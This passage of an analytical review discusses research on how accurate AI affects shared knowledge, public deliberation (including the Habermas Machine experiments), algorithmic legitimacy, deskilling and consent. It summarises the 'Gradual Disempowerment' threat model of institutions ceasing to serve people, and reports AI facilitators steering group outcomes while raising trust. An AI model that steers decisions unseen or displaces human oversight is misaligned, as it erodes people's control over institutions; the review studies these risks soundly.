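Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension that Kallel and El Louadi don't discuss. In the extension, AI adds a fixed amount of *synthetic data*, which is new information about the general fact that requires no human effort. The stock of shared knowledge then never falls to zero, but it still settles at a lower level when the AI's personal advice is more accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs.

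Whether the stock runs down depends on how much AI adds to it. In the simplified example with an accuracy of 0.6, the stock would settle at 0.5 if AI added 0.02 every period. If AI added 0.04, a full stock would stay full. Kallel and El Louadi also suggest that AI could help people share more of what they learn, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. If these contributions grow as AI gets more accurate, the stock could grow too. The extension doesn't cover this possibility because it holds AI's contribution fixed.

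In another extension, more accurate AI also improves how well a community pools what people learn. The stock of shared knowledge still shrinks towards zero as accuracy rises without limit, as long as pooling doesn't improve too quickly. Nobody has measured how quickly pooling improves.

Older experts might also keep shared knowledge from running out. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is alike and lives for one period. Real communities include people who have spent decades learning a subject and now mainly want to pass it on. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution helped keep the young alive and passed on what they knew. A retired surgeon who teaches isn't looking for advice on her own cases, so AI doesn't reduce her reason to teach.

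Robbins points out that these experts would have the same effect in the equations as synthetic data. If so, they would keep the stock of shared knowledge from collapsing to zero, but it would still fall as AI improved. As with Bainbridge's plant operators, the next generation may never get the experience needed to replace them, so these experts might only delay the loss.

### Whether people would really stop learning

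Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity of effort, which Kallel and El Louadi see as a central weakness. An elasticity above 4 is high, since it implies that people would cut their effort by more than a third if the reward for learning fell by 10 per cent. Doctors and lawyers have other reasons to keep learning, such as licensing rules, legal liability and pride in their work. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about the minimum years of training that medicine requires. So if collapse happens at all, it seems more likely in fields where people learn only to get a task done and nobody checks what they know.

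The threshold could also be higher than 4. In a further extension, a little effort can produce a relatively large amount of public knowledge. If public knowledge grows with the square root of effort, for example, collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring people's response by comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times and counting what they contribute publicly. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show directly whether the elasticity is above 4, because they define elasticity as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward. They also acknowledge that such a study would capture only short-run changes in visible contributions.

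People may also use the time they save to learn something else. The engineer who no longer hunts for faults might design a new tool and publish it. The model can't represent this, because it gives effort only one use. It also can't represent new kinds of knowledge, such as how to judge an AI's work. Kallel and El Louadi think the model's central mechanism would fail if people systematically moved their effort to work that adds to public knowledge. Studies in which AI makes workers faster don't settle whether this happens, because they rarely track what people do with the time they save.

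Predictions like this have often been wrong. Kallel and El Louadi note that Socrates, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, warned that writing would make people forgetful, and that people later had similar fears about printing and the internet. But they accept that AI is importantly different because it can do the reasoning for the reader, rather than only store and spread it, as books do.

### Evidence from public question sites

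The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared the site with four others that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, many of whom couldn't easily access ChatGPT. The other two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

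Six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of posts on Stack Overflow, questions and answers combined, had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The fall averaged 15 per cent over the six months. For questions alone it averaged about 10 per cent, though the evidence for this was weaker. The remaining posts received much the same votes as before, and experienced users cut back as well as less experienced ones, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have replaced only poor questions from beginners.

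Newer data show a much larger fall. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that by November 2025, questions about 30 programming languages were about 80 per cent below their earlier trend. They had no comparison sites for this estimate, so it includes the effect of anything else that drove people away. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) illustrates the problem. Questions on a similar site for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. But the cryptocurrency market also slumped in 2022 and 2023, and an earlier slump had cut questions by 64 per cent before chatbots were available.

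Counting questions may also overstate the loss of knowledge, since yet another question about a basic command adds very little. Han and colleagues found that basic questions fell from about a third of all questions about the language Python to 7 per cent, while advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. If the same shift happened in all 30 languages, the number of advanced questions would be only about 20 to 30 per cent below trend. This rough calculation suggests that the site lost far less of its most valuable material than the 80 per cent figure implies.

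Other sites may not have lost anything, at least at first. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that offer practical advice, for example on law or personal finance, with 90 hobby communities. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 per cent relative to the hobby communities. The data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. AI-written posts had increased too little to hide a fall as large as earlier research on Reddit had reported.

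Ibrahim and Zaki also ran their analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and found that different types of Reddit community were already diverging by as much as other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT. They criticise the Stack Overflow study because its comparison can't exclude causes that affected Stack Overflow alone. This is a reasonable concern, but the fall there was unusually abrupt, and it was larger for widely used programming languages, which AI had more data to learn from, so ChatGPT probably caused a substantial part of it. The Reddit result is good evidence that the same thing didn't happen everywhere, though it covers a period when far fewer people used AI.

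Even on Stack Overflow, a fall in posts doesn't prove that programmers think less. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and company documents. An engineer could spend an hour working through a fault with a chatbot and learn as much as she would have by writing a post.

This would be good for her own skills but wouldn't help the next engineer, who can't read her chat. In the model, her effort hasn't fallen, but the community pools less of it, which also shrinks the stock of shared knowledge. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe this as a shift of knowledge from the public to the companies that own the AI. If a company trains its next model on such chats, some of the knowledge may reach other people through the AI's answers, perhaps more widely than through a forum post. But the company would control access to the knowledge, and rival developers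 couldn't learn from it.

### One AI for everyone or several

If AI companies pool what people know, the method matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, studies this. Nobody in its model makes an effort to learn. Each person starts with one piece of information, then repeatedly averages her own belief with her neighbours' beliefs and the output of an AI, which itself learns from what people believe. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how close their shared belief is to the best estimate they could have made by pooling all the original information.

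A single AI that updates quickly can easily make shared knowledge worse. Suppose a large group and a small group talk mostly among themselves. The large group's views already carry too much weight, and the AI learns and repeats them to everyone. It then learns from beliefs it has helped to form. If it updates fast enough, almost no weighting of the two groups' data reliably improves on having no AI across the paper's range of communities. Slower updating makes reliable improvement possible.

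The paper also considers separate AIs for separate topics. Suppose fishermen know about tides and farmers know about soil. One AI that learns about tides only from fishermen and another that learns about soil only from farmers will improve beliefs about both topics. Replacing them with a single AI makes beliefs worse on at least one topic, because the more weight it gives to fishermen, the less it learns from farmers.

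This result depends on the single AI weighting its sources the same way on every topic. A real chatbot might learn to rely on fishermen for tides and farmers for soil, and so could avoid much of the problem. The harm also fits the correctness test less well than the loss of effort does, because the AI's output drifts away from the best estimate.

### The proposal to limit accuracy

If too much accuracy lowers welfare, a regulator could limit it. Acemoglu and colleagues' paper on knowledge collapse considers *garbling*, or adding random noise to the AI's advice. It finds that for a community at risk of collapse, the best garbling policy has two phases. The regulator first blocks the AI's personal advice completely, so people go back to learning for themselves and the stock of shared knowledge recovers. It then allows advice up to the level of accuracy that maximises long-run welfare. The regulator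 can skip the first phase if the stock is already large enough, but if the stock is too small, it won't recover even under a complete block.

The proof compares policies by average welfare over an infinite future, so welfare lost during a temporary block doesn't affect the comparison, however long the block lasts. That is hard to accept for medical advice, because patients would receive worse treatment than doctors could have given them, to benefit patients not yet born.

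Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce such a limit. A developer that made its product worse would lose customers to its rivals, so countries would have to agree on a limit and check that everyone respected it. They think rules for particular professions would be more realistic.

A regulator would also have to know where to set the limit. In the model, the best level of accuracy for a community that pools knowledge extremely well and is at risk of collapse is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse. A regulator that overestimated the collapse level by 25 per cent would therefore set the limit above the true level and allow the collapse. Nobody has yet estimated this level for any real community.

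A safer alternative is to improve how people pool what they learn. In the model, this raises welfare at any level of AI accuracy, as long as the community hasn't already collapsed. It would help even if the elasticity of effort turned out to be low, and nobody would have to receive worse advice.

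## What public deliberation loses when AI supplies the answer

A town can pool what its residents think without any of them talking to each other. To decide whether to close the high street to cars, it could use any of three methods:

- **Adding up opinions:** each resident votes or fills in a survey, and the council counts the answers. Nobody has to give a reason or listen to one.
- **Deliberating:** residents meet, give reasons for their views and answer one another's objections before they decide.
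- **Mediated discussion:** a go-between helps them. A mediator may chair a meeting, or may hear each resident privately and then propose a statement they could all accept.

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for deliberation. People must justify their claims, listen to others attentively and respectfully, and reach a shared decision. A survey doesn't meet these requirements, even if every respondent has thought hard. Private mediation is a borderline case, because participants give their reasons to the mediator instead of to each other.

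There are three main reasons to value deliberation. It may lead to better decisions, because people contribute what they know from experience, such as a shopkeeper who knows when deliveries arrive or a cyclist who knows which junction is dangerous. It may give the losing side a reason to accept the result, since the winners had to hear and answer its case. And it may teach citizens to argue and listen, which they will need to do in later decisions.

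The evidence for these benefits is mixed. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites studies in which people who took part in organised deliberations learned more about the issues, moderated their views and became more willing to accept outcomes they hadn't wanted. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports that research on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen citizens discuss a public question, has found both better and worse decisions, and both more and less political participation afterwards.

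### A machine that knows what people would agree on

Suppose the council acquires a machine that correctly reports what residents would agree on after an ideal discussion, with full information, good faith and as much time as they needed. It reports that they would close the street at weekends only. The argument for skipping the real discussion runs as follows:

1. The machine's decision is at least as good as any that residents would reach by talking.
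2. If it is at least as good, residents have as much reason to accept it from the machine as from their own discussion.
3. Discussion has no other benefit that would justify the time it takes.
4. So residents should adopt the machine's decision without discussing it.

People who value deliberation for different reasons have to reject different premises. Those who care only about better decisions have to reject the first. This is difficult because the argument assumes the machine is right, so they can only doubt that such a machine is possible. For example, if an ideal discussion could have ended in agreement on either weekend closure or a one-way street, depending on who spoke first, there would be no single agreement for the machine to report.

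Chwalisz and colleagues raise a related doubt about companies that simulate a public from data on people's behaviour. They argue that participants in a deliberation come to understand one another's positions and use them to fix weaknesses in the proposals, which is more than averaging the views they arrived with. This is a good objection to a machine that only averages, but it wouldn't apply to one that could predict what people would learn from each other. However, the obvious way to check that prediction would be to hold the discussion.

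Some people value deliberation because it gives the losing side a reason to accept the result, and they reject the second premise. People who value what citizens learn from deliberating reject the third. Both groups can reject these premises even if the machine is perfect, so these two losses pass the correctness test.

Developers have begun to build systems that resemble this machine. *Habermolt* (2026) uses AI representatives to deliberate on people's behalf, because participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, even though AI has made mediators much faster. If deliberation is valuable partly as practice, much of its value lies in the effort of taking part.

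### Why being right may not be enough

The philosopher David Estlund argues that being right doesn't by itself give anyone authority over other people. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher presents this as a reply to the argument for *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. That argument holds that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and that some people are better at identifying the good ones. It seems to follow that those people should rule. According to Danaher, Estlund objects that a procedure for making binding rules must be justifiable to the people who have to obey them, through reasons they can understand. Superior knowledge doesn't meet this condition if those people can't recognise it.

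Ruth could ignore her adviser, but a shopkeeper who drives down the closed street will get a fine. If the shopkeeper asks why she has to obey, the council can say only that she would have agreed after a discussion that never took place. A majority vote would also bind her against her will, but she would have had a vote and a chance to change her neighbours' minds.

A defender of the machine could reply that residents might deliberate once, vote to adopt it and keep the power to vote it out. Its decisions would then have authority for much the same reason as an elected council's. This seems to answer most of Estlund's objection, as long as residents can still judge whether to keep the machine.

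Danaher extends the argument to what he calls *algocracy*, in which algorithms organise public decisions and limit how far people can take part in them. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, because people must be able to participate in a legitimate procedure and understand it, and algorithms make both harder. He compares this to Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions.

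Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind an algorithm's decision, because the state uses force against people on the basis of such decisions. They needn't understand every detail, but taxpayers, for example, need to know more than that an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders. He thinks such scrutiny will often be difficult because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, machine-learning systems often produce outputs without explanations, and each new algorithm depends on many others.

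But Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should stop using algorithms. They can catch tax evasion that overworked officials would miss, and a carefully designed one might be less biased than a person. He thinks we have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding.

The council's machine could avoid part of his objection by printing, in plain English, the reasons residents would have agreed on. Residents could then understand and criticise the case for weekend closure. But they still wouldn't know whether the machine's prediction was correct, and they would have taken no part in the decision.

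Experiments can't settle these arguments about what makes a decision legitimate, but they can show what makes people *feel* that it is. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people, all of whom faced decisions that went against their preferences. Some used a display that combined predicted support for a policy with personal experiences that an AI interviewer had collected from others. These participants saw the decisions as more legitimate and understood other people's perspectives better. This supports the idea that people on the losing side want to know why others disagree with them, but it also suggests that they may not need a live discussion to find out.

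### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built a system that tries to find what a group can agree on. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. They tested it in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

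1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
3. The members ranked the statements that did best and privately wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The system wrote revised statements in response, and the members ranked those too. They then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

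The whole process took about 15 minutes per question, and no member spoke to another.

In each of 75 groups, one person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. The others preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. These mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI is better than an experienced mediator.

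The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change in a control condition where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. However, these people didn't talk to each other, so the experiment can't show whether AI mediation works better than a conversation.

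The results on minority views are more complicated. In groups that started out divided, the minority made up 29 per cent of members on average. The researchers used embeddings to estimate how much each side's opinions influenced the statements. The minority had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 after the criticisms. But people's own views moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. Someone with an unpopular view might therefore find her objection in the final text and still end up with fewer allies, though she has no grounds for complaint if the others changed their minds for good reasons.

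Tessler and colleagues also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no significant link between these shifts and any slant in the AI's statements, though the analysis was exploratory and could have missed a small effect.

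The experiments measured approval and agreement, so they don't show that the groups reached better decisions. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. The experiments also didn't test whether anyone became better at deliberating. Participants got some practice from having to give reasons and criticise a draft, but they never had to answer a person who disagreed with them.

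*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) makes a similar criticism, calling the process a very controlled form of deliberation because participants can't interact directly. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships that are part of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose some benefits of meeting in person, such as the chance to build relationships, but it protects people from pressure to say what others want to hear.

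*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports another criticism, Volpe's argument that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) partly answers this by explaining that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement could report that the group agrees on weekend closure but disagrees about parking, which would tell residents what to discuss next. This answer works only if the system reports disagreement clearly even when hiding it would win higher approval.

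Later evidence gives more reason for caution. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money between charities. AI facilitators didn't significantly improve consensus or make participation more equal, but people still preferred discussions with one. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI had steered the outcome. So people's trust in a mediated discussion is a poor test of whether the mediator is neutral, just as users' ratings are a poor test of whether a chatbot is good for them.

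People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially those already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show them what an AI would produce, so they might feel differently after trying it.

AI can help with a discussion without proposing what people should agree on. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed position on the policy. The two people still had to answer each other, so they did more of the deliberating themselves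 than they would have if AI had proposed what to agree on.

### What citizens learn by deliberating

*Deliberative Muscles & AI* is mainly a defence of what people learn by taking part in citizens' assemblies, which DemocracyNext, the institute that published it, promotes. Chwalisz and colleagues compare the abilities that deliberation requires to muscles, which weaken without exercise. They list seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (which includes sharing feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

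Chwalisz and colleagues judge a tool by whether people keep the ability after they lose the tool. An abacus passes, because people who train with one remain good at arithmetic without it. By this standard, they think participants lose almost nothing when AI translates or transcribes. When AI writes the first summary of a discussion, participants lose some practice, though the time saved may be worth it. But if AI makes sense of the discussion for them, or takes the place of meeting other people, they lose what the deliberation was for. Chwalisz and colleagues don't settle the hard case where AI produces a better recommendation that participants understand but couldn't have reached themselves.

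They admit that researchers haven't yet tested most of these tools in this way, so they have to infer which ones are likely to weaken people's abilities. Most of the research they draw on is about individuals who use AI, such as the essay writers in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Their claim about groups of citizens is plausible but still a prediction.

It's also unclear how much practice citizens would lose if AI replaced the assemblies. Chwalisz and colleagues count just over 1,000 such processes worldwide, and Enríquez and colleagues put a typical citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 members. Even at 200 each, that would have involved only about 200,000 people. Most citizens get whatever practice they have from arguing at work, at home or in clubs, so the larger danger is that they ask an AI instead of having those arguments. The experiments above didn't measure whether this happens.

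Enríquez and colleagues see the small size of assemblies as a reason to use AI. At present, they say, either a few people can deliberate seriously or many can participate superficially. AI could summarise thousands of contributions, keep discussions civil and prompt large numbers of people to reflect, at little extra cost per person.

They share the worry that people who let AI form their opinions will become worse at reasoning. They also think that consensus produced by AI without human deliberation would lack the civic learning that makes agreement valuable. So they support AI only if it leaves people free to reach their own conclusions, encourages mutual respect, gives everyone an equal chance to be heard, and assists citizens without taking over their role. It can make information easier to find, but it shouldn't shorten the work of weighing that information.

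Enríquez and colleagues also distinguish AI that finds agreement in what people have written from AI that generates a statement for people to agree on. The second kind risks replacing people's deliberation. The Habermas Machine seems to be of this kind, although its users can criticise and reject what it writes. But Enríquez and colleagues also cite it as an example of AI that can identify agreement, so it isn't clear how strictly they would apply the distinction.

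The two papers mostly agree about what AI shouldn't do, but they differ over summaries. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to condense thousands of contributions, while Chwalisz and colleagues worry that people won't recognise an AI's summary as their own work. Whether a summary helps seems to depend on what would have happened without it. A summary that leads ten thousand residents who would never have met to consider one opposing argument gives them practice they wouldn't have had, but one that replaces an assembly of a hundred people takes practice away from them. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, and that parts of their proposal have worked only in carefully designed settings.

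### When institutions stop needing people

A council has practical reasons to listen to residents as well as moral ones. It needs their knowledge, their taxes and their cooperation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments, economies and cultures could stop serving people if AI removed such needs. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions can't function without human work and thought.
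2. As AI gets better at this work, institutions will need people less.
3. Competition will push firms and states to make the change, because those that hold back will fall behind.
4. Institutions will then have less reason to respond to people, who will also have less power to make them respond.

The change in one institution could speed up change in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers could use their wealth to influence laws that might otherwise protect those workers.

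On the state, Kulveit and colleagues emphasise taxes, security and law. A government that taxes the profits of AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them productive. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may find them too complex to challenge. Elections could continue while their results mattered less and less.

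This could happen even if every AI system were accurate and did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent it, so their argument passes the correctness test. They describe a much greater loss than weaker debating skills, and they think the result could be permanent and might even include human extinction.

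Their argument is about the future, and they don't measure how much of this has already happened. Their best historical evidence comes from *rentier states*, whose governments get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens, who tend to be less involved in politics as a result. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians compete for their votes. Both examples suggest that established democratic institutions can keep a government responsive to people whose work it doesn't need.

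Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway and its pensioners belong to a society that still depends on most people's work. They think it is hard to see how much this dependence matters because we have never seen a society without it. This reply is fair, but it also means we can't test their prediction directly against any past society. Researchers could look for early signs by checking whether public agencies that replace staff with AI become slower to act on complaints or less likely to change a policy after a public consultation.

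## Whether a convenience people choose can be a harm

Most people who hand work to AI do so because they want to. A sceptic can use this to argue that lost skills, deference and the rest aren't harms at all:

1. People use AI because it benefits them by their own lights.
2. A benefit that someone freely chooses is not a harm.
3. Earlier tools caused the same alarms, and people adapted.
4. So the supposed harms of accurate AI are mostly prices that people are willing to pay, and they will adapt to whatever they lose.

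If the first two premises had no exceptions, they would nearly settle the question. The third is a reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found an exception, since the critics of writing and calculators presumably thought they had found one too.

The first premise is true of most users but not all. Some employees use AI because their manager insists. A job applicant may use it only because her rivals do, and would prefer that none of them did. But most of the dispute is about the other two premises.

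### Gaining time and losing a skill

Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a harm. Carlson (2018) gives a standard version of the *comparative account*, on which an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not happened.

Suppose an accountant lets an AI reconcile her ledgers. She gains five hours a week, which she spends with her children, and after some years she can no longer do the work herself. If the extra time adds 10 units to her well-being and losing the skill takes away 6, she is 4 units better off overall. But if she later misses out on a job because she can't do the work unaided, losing the skill might take away 15 units, leaving her 5 units worse off. It may take years to find out which happened.

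The accountant's lost skill is a *pro tanto* harm even if she is better off overall. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* distinguishes pro tanto harm, which is bad for a person in one respect, from overall harm. A footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal may be better off overall because she gets a bonus, but the twisted ankle is still a pro tanto harm.

The second premise is plausible only for overall harm, and even then its plausibility depends on what we compare the accountant's situation with. Suppose a different assistant would have saved her four hours a week and kept her in practice, leaving her 8 units better off than with no AI. The assistant she used left her 4 units better off than with no AI, so she is 4 units worse off than she would have been with the other one. Her choice to use AI is no evidence about the other assistant, because nobody offered it to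 her.

The comparative account also counts non-acquisition as a harm, because the trainee is worse off than he would have been. The account has more trouble when something else would have caused the same loss. If he hadn't used this assistant, he might have used a rival's and learned just as little, so no single developer seems to have harmed him. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. In a paper described in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh calls such accounts dominant but argues that they face a more general objection than these special cases. We can still use the comparison here if we state the baseline, which for the trainee is training without any such assistant.

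### Four exceptions to consent

**Harms to other people.** A person can accept a harm only on her own behalf. An engineer who asks a chatbot instead of posting on a forum can't consent for the next engineer, who searches the forum and finds no answer. This exception covers the depletion of shared knowledge, the loss of public deliberation, homogenisation where it hurts a whole group, and harm to patients whose doctor has lost a skill. The two firms that shared a hiring algorithm are a clear case, because each gained from its own choice and lost more from the other's. But we still have to check whether other people end up worse off. The next engineer probably has a chatbot too, and if it solves her problem, she may be no worse off without the forum post.

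**Losses the chooser can't foresee.** Consent covers only what a person could reasonably have known about. This exception covers deskilling and especially non-acquisition, because a trainee who has never reconciled a ledger can't easily tell what he is giving up. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites Risko and Gilbert's finding that people often decide what to offload based on mistaken beliefs about their own minds. The exception doesn't cover a student who copies her homework the night before an exam, because she knows roughly what she is risking. It also weakens as people learn about the losses, since a trainee who reads the evidence and carries on as before has been warned.

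**Short-term choices that a person later rejects.** Late at night, a student may care more about finishing an assignment than understanding it, and a month later wish she had chosen differently. This exception covers some cases of lost learning and deference, including those of the users who regretted sending messages Claude had written. Regret alone is weak evidence, though. A man of fifty may regret never learning the piano, but if he had spent his evenings practising, he might now regret neglecting his friends. The evidence is stronger if the person recognises the conflict at the time. For example, a student who tells her assistant to refuse when she asks for answers has shown that she wants to learn the material even when she is tempted to skip the work.

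**Preferences that have adapted to the loss.** In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. Someone who can no longer make decisions alone may similarly come to think deciding alone is overrated. This exception covers deference, and homogenisation if people stop wanting alternatives they no longer see. But people also change their preferences for good reasons. A driver who switches to an automatic car and stops caring about changing gear hasn't deceived herself. And as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, users may approve of disempowering conversations because they have a robust desire to defer. If so, their preferences haven't adapted to any loss.

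To test whether losing an ability harmed someone, we could ask whether she would take it back if she could do so without any effort or sacrifice. The fox in Aesop's fable, who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them, would presumably eat them if someone gave him a ladder. But a person whose preferences had adapted completely might refuse, so this test could miss the worst cases.

The sceptic is right that losing a skill doesn't harm an adult who knows what she is giving up, affects nobody else, still approves of her choice years later and wouldn't want the skill back, because none of the exceptions applies to her.

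### What happened to skills after earlier tools

Kallel and El Louadi think the history of failed alarms should lower our confidence in new ones. This is reasonable, but how much it should do so depends on what happened to the skills those alarms were about.

Socrates' warning about writing in the *Phaedrus* is hard to check, because nobody tested the memories of ancient Greeks before and after they learned to write. Few people today could recite a long epic poem, so he may have been partly right about memory. If so, the loss has mattered little, because people can look up the poem. When Kallel and El Louadi say that writing extended memory, they are describing what people can do with their books rather than from memory alone.

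The evidence on calculators is much better. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving skills. This is the best precedent for sceptics, because students kept the skill itself. But their teachers presumably went on teaching arithmetic, so the studies support using calculators alongside lessons, not in place of them.

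Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to AI, because most people use it with no teacher and no lessons. Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability* (2024), reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18:

| Ability | Correlation with GPS use | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of one's surroundings | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Sense of direction, as people rated their own | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
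| Finding and following a route | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The two negative correlations are small, corresponding to about 3 and 6 per cent of the differences between people. The result for finding a route is too imprecise to show whether GPS helps or harms.

It is also unclear how much of this GPS caused. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings. Of the experiments in which people navigated with or without GPS, two found that GPS users learned less about the area, two found that they learned more in at least some respects, and two found no difference. Miola and colleagues rated 69 per cent of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias. According to *How is GPS used?*, one explanation for the link is that people who depend on GPS don't exercise their own ability. But people who were always bad at finding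 their way may use GPS more.

Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tried to separate these explanations. They tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal on virtual mazes and retested 13 of them about three years later. Drivers who had used GPS more between the tests declined more steeply on some measures, such as drawing a map of a maze from memory. Of the 22 correlations the researchers calculated for these 13 people, 7 were significant, and all 7 suggested that GPS was harmful.

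Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS caused the decline, because the heavier users hadn't rated their sense of direction any lower than the others had. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. Drivers who rated themselves higher learned one maze faster but did worse when tested on it, and they did no better in the other maze. The heavier users could have been worse navigators all along without knowing it. GPS may well weaken people's ability to find their way without it, but the evidence for a lasting loss is weak.

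Some earlier warnings were at least partly right, so counting only the ones that proved wrong would make the historical record look more reassuring than it is. Margondai and colleagues cite research on pilots by Casner and colleagues, who found that cockpit automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

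In the sceptic's favour, Margondai and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, which found that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that technology generally dulls the mind, although people with healthy minds may find technology easier to use.

"People adapted" can therefore mean that they kept the skill, as with calculators in school, or that they stopped needing it, as most drivers have stopped needing paper maps. Losing a skill is safe only if the tool stays available and people don't need the skill for anything else. AI may not fit this pattern because it can do people's thinking for them, though Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with limited support so far. AI also does many different tasks, so when people move on to new work, as they did after earlier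 inventions, it may be able to do that work too.

### Whether a tool can be part of the thinker

The sceptic can also deny that the accountant has lost a skill. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up its address on 53rd Street, while Inga remembers it. We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same about Otto, because his notebook plays the role that memory plays for her.

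On this view, the accountant's skill now belongs to a system made up of her and the AI. Testing her without the AI would be like testing Otto without his notebook. The view also implies that Liu and colleagues caused a loss of ability, rather than discovering one, when they removed the assistant from people's screens.

Clark and Chalmers have some sympathy for the objection that a person's real abilities are the ones she can take anywhere, but they think reliable access is what matters. Even the brain's abilities aren't always available, since people sleep and get drunk.

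"The Extended Mind" describes four features of Otto's reliance on his notebook. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, he accepts that information automatically, and he consciously accepted it in the past. The paper leaves open whether the fourth feature is necessary. Current chatbots differ from the notebook in access, control and the user's ability to check the information.

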